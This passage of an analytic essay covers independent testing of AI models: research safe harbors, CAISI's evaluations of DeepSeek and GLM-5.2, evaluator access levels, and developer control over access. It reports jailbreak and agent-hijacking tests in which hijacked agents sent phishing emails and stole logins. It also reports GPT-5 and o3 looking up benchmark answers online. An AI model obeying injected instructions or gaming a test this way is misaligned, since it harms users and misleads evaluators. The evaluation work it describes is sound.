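Several companies already had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as someone breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A tester with embarrassing findings can't rely much on such a promise, because the company can decide after reading them. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted testers to be able to prove their good faith in court.

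### Telling researchers from attackers

Developers have a serious reason to be wary of exempting everyone who claims to be doing research. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help write a fraudulent email sends much the same messages as a fraudster, and fraudsters would claim the exemption too.

Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 accounts for seeking forbidden outputs, and 20 of them belong to researchers. All 1,000 users appeal, and the reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly. They restore 19 researchers but also 49 of the 980 misusers, so more than 70% of the restored accounts belong to misusers. If only one misuser in twenty appeals, the reviewers restore the same 19 researchers and only two or three misusers. The safe harbor is therefore practical if the process deters misusers from appealing.

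Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. A university or non-profit organisation could vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own key and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, after a suspension, the developer could have independent reviewers assess the case against published criteria. A fraudster is unlikely to give a university their name, or to have reported flaws to the developer before being caught.

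Vetting could exclude people like Southen, an artist with no university affiliation, and a developer could still choose only friendly organisations as partners. Anyone can request a review after a suspension, but they have no access in the meantime.

Longpre and colleagues also argue that the present rules deter researchers more than attackers. Attackers have already decided to break the rules and can look for another account if banned, while researchers have to publish under their real names and describe what they did, which gives the developer the evidence it needs to enforce its terms. This argument is persuasive for flaws that attackers already know about. For new flaws, developers can reasonably worry that a published method will spread before they have a fix, which is why the duty to report to the developer first is important.

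OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading an early draft, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope unclear. For example, an independent journalist testing for political bias might not count as academic, and bias might not count as a vulnerability.

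## Evaluating AI models without the developer's cooperation

Nobody needs a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. In 2025, the US government tested such models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and published a harsh assessment. The scores look broadly sound, although the government had an obvious interest in a bad result. Outsiders can learn much less about closed models, and the best tests of them depend on access that the developer can refuse. Evaluators can therefore have reason to fear the developers they grade, whereas in credit rating the agencies are alleged to pressure the companies they rate.

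### A government grades a foreign competitor

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish its findings. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service.

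In December 2025 CAISI published scores for most of these models alongside its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of them each solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
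| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by about 30 points on the two cyber benchmarks but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on three of the eight and higher than gpt-oss on six. Of the four American models in the comparison, only gpt-oss had downloadable weights, so a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have preferred V3.1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" fits the cyber results much better than the others.

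DeepSeek did worse on security. CAISI exposed AI agents, which use tools such as email on someone's behalf, to malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

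Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

### Objections to the method and the motive

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes open models himself, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He points out that its report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. This is a fair answer to anyone who read the report as proof of spying, but CAISI's main security findings were about problems such as agents obeying a stranger's email, which are dangerous whoever built the agent. Hartford's case against Lutnick is stronger. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but tests of three models from one company can't show that. CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. It described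 its findings as preliminary and acknowledged limits in its methods, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

A second objection concerns what CAISI compared. A company that runs a model as a service can add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but a downloaded model comes without them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese developer, states that in the security tests the closed American models had their filters on and the Chinese models had none. CAISI warned that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. The comparison is right for a bank that plans to run the model on its own servers, but it is less informative about the risk to someone who uses the developer's app.

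Concern about the motive for CAISI's test of DeepSeek is harder to dismiss, because the government that ordered the test wants American companies to win and announced the results as a victory. CAISI wasn't trying to sell DeepSeek anything, so the suspicion against Moody's does not apply, but a grader can also be unfair because it favours a competitor.

CAISI's later results are the best evidence on whether politics influenced its scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The earlier finding on cost had therefore largely reversed within a year. In July CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at its release, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks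 worked on it. A center that shaded its scores to please the White House would have had little reason to publish any of this. Politics seem to have affected which companies CAISI grades in public, and how ministers describe the grades, more than the grades themselves.

### What an uninvited test added

DeepSeek's own published scores for V4 Pro put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

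To turn separate scores into a single measure, CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts the models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

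Most of V4 Pro's shortfall came from three benchmarks. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning), by 16 on PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language), and by 14 on a set of cyber challenges. It was slightly ahead on all three mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek had not reported results on any of the three benchmarks where it did badly. A developer that chooses which scores to publish has the same advantage as an issuer that chooses which rating to publish, and an outside evaluator can remove that advantage. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

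The public can't see the questions in PortBench or in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. One possible explanation for the shortfall is that V4 Pro was trained on some of the public questions, or ones very like them. But V4 Pro also did badly on the cyber challenges, which are public, so it may simply be weaker at long practical tasks. Secret questions also make CAISI's results harder to check. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, which limits how far CAISI could mark the model down without someone noticing, but no outsider can repeat PortBench.

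The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weights the results. It counts five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only reasoning test in its table for V4 Pro, carries as much weight as all the mathematics benchmarks together. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably shorten the lag. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's results imply a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber tasks, measured from the release of the American models it matched.

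### What closed models withhold

CAISI could do all this without DeepSeek's consent because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. The developer also cannot limit the number of questions or quietly replace the model halfway through a test, and its only option is to keep the next model closed.

A tester who has the weights can also do much more than ask the model questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators ask questions and read the answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and train it further on their own examples. White-box access gives them access to everything, including the numbers the model computes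 internally while producing an answer. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine these kinds of model access with the information and time evaluators need.

| Level | What the developer provides | What a test can support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including to versions without refusals or filters, and to the model's written reasoning; basic information; at least 20 working days | The model has certain dangerous abilities or obvious flaws. If evaluators find none, this is only basic reassurance |
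| AL2 | Grey-box access as well; details of the developer's own tests and of how it will run the model; at least 20 working days | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, and on how well its safeguards resist a targeted attack |
| AL3 | White-box access as well; a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports; more than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate of risk, including whether the model hides abilities, and a check on the developer's own claims |

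Even AL1, the lowest level, requires the developer's help. An uninvited tester with an ordinary account on a closed model doesn't reach it, because the account gives access only after release and with the filters on. A tester who downloads DeepSeek's weights has all the model access of AL3 but little of the information, since the weights don't come with the training data or the company's internal test reports.

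CAISI did not try to strip the refusals out of GLM-5.2, although anyone who downloads a model can try this. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's code without stating a criminal purpose. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Showing that refusals make GLM-5.2 safe would require a test in which someone tried to remove them.

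According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator seems to have had white-box access to a closed model. They think developers could already provide AL2, one of the access levels they propose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues suggest using their levels to define it.

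However, researchers do not yet use these labels in the same way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but puts a model's raw written reasoning in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1, so a reader who learns that an evaluator had "AL1 access" still needs to ask what the evaluator could see.

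### How a test after release can mislead

Filters are the most obvious reason a test through the public interface can understate a model's ability. If a model can solve 60 of 100 cyber tasks and its filters block 40% of the tasks, the tester will see it solve about 36. That is a good estimate of what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but it understates what a thief who stole the weights could get. To measure the most that American models could do, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these safeguards switched off. The public versions have them on, so an uninvited tester could not have run the same comparison.

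Usage limits can also keep testers from finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester limited to 200 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 to bring that chance below 5%. A criminal with many accounts may find the dangerous answer first. Grey-box access would help, since an evaluator who can read the model's probabilities may spot an unlikely answer before the model gives it.

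An outsider may also not know how to get the best from a model. Z.ai publishes a prompt that tells GLM-5.2 how to set out its answers to mathematics questions. Without it, CAISI's scores were 5% to 10% lower. A developer that shared such advice only with friendly evaluators could make every other evaluator's scores look low.

Errors can also raise a model's score. In a separate review, CAISI found that models sometimes solved a benchmark task by looking up the answer on the internet. GPT-5 did this three times on Cybench and OpenAI's o3 once, while no DeepSeek model did. This favoured the American models but could not have changed the result. Even if GPT-5 had received full credit for all three tasks, removing them would cut its score from 73.5% to about 66%, still far above DeepSeek V3.1's 40%. CAISI found the lookups by reading records of what the models had done, whereas a tester who saw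 only final answers would have credited GPT-5 with solving the problems.

Evaluators can overstate a model's danger more easily than its ability. An evaluator might jailbreak a model into describing how to make a poison and report a serious hazard, when the description is wrong or anyone could find it in a library. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and more information from the developer would reduce such false alarms. Access before release does not guarantee accuracy, because the developer may keep changing the model during the evaluation. But if evaluators find something dangerous before release, the developer can still decide not to release the model.

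### The case for limiting access

Developers say they restrict access for security. Hurel and colleagues examined that reason in a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops, consulted 39 experts in all, and listed seven risks. An intruder might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways past its safeguards. Someone might leak information by accident, criminals might steal an evaluator's login, or the login might still work after the project ends.

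They then rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. They rate ordinary questioning as a high risk for getting past safeguards but only a medium risk for theft, which would require training a copy on a huge number of answers. Permission to read the weights raises the risk of theft to high, and permission to change them raises the risk of tampering to high.

The closest thing to a real example is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The whole model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. This shows that a single leak is enough to make a model public and that nobody can undo it. Hurel and colleagues' other examples mostly concern hackers, criminals and careless contractors. They say that their examples are not necessarily about evaluators and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their ratings are expert judgments, not counts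 of incidents. Google, which has an interest in keeping its models closed, supported the work, but Hurel and colleagues want safeguards that match the risk, not closed models or blanket restrictions.

Many of those safeguards are routine in other industries. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work on them remotely, or give evaluators accounts that expire on a fixed date. These measures make security a weaker reason for refusing all access, though a small company may struggle to find the staff to run them.

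### Who can end the access

A borrower could not stop Moody's from publishing a rating, and the developer of a closed model can't stop an evaluator from publishing its results. But the developer can decide who gets to test its next model before release. An evaluator that loses early access has to wait until release to start testing, and then works with filters on and without the developer's advice. Evaluators that want to keep early access therefore have a reason to be tactful, much like a rating agency that hopes to be hired for an issuer's next deal.

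Developers already limit how long outside evaluators can test their models. The European code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, yet Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. A release date seems a likelier cause than punishment, because a private evaluator and a government one received the same treatment. But a developer that wanted to punish a critic could allow a few days fewer or leave out a useful document, and the critic would have trouble proving why. Evidence of retaliation would have to come from comparing evaluators' access before and after they published something unwelcome. Outsiders could make that comparison if every evaluator stated its terms of access along with its results.

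This dependence also affects what evaluators can vouch for. For one report, METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI models can do alone, could not inspect all of OpenAI's internal results. It relied on the company's statement that nothing in them contradicted METR's findings.

CAISI can grade DeepSeek without DeepSeek's help, but it tests American models before release under voluntary agreements, as Hurel and colleagues explain, and NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government. It therefore needs the goodwill of the companies whose models it compares with China's. This dependence did not stop it from publishing GPT-5's lookups. Its own government may have more power over it than any developer does. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), written by a US senator in June, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined in the unit.

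Credit raters have been accused of using low unsolicited ratings to pressure companies into becoming customers. The same accusation would fit an AI evaluator that published unsolicited scores and also sold testing or security advice to the companies it scored. Hannover Re thought its credit rating was used this way. The pressure would be weakest on developers that publish their weights, because they could ask anyone else to repeat the test. A closed developer could respond by publishing its own results, but readers would have to trust the developer.

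In September 2026, some developers promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company and could see far more than an outsider with an account. They could settle questions that no public test can, such as whether a developer left a bad result out of its report. But they would be there only with the developer's permission, so their independence will depend on whether the developer can remove them after a critical finding and whether they may publish without its approval.

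A public body with legal powers can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This comes closest to giving an outsider both independence and good access to a closed model. The Commission may use this power only to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, when the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The threat of a fine gives even a developer that would ignore a critical blog post good reason to cooperate, and the Commission doesn't need the developer's favour to test its next model.
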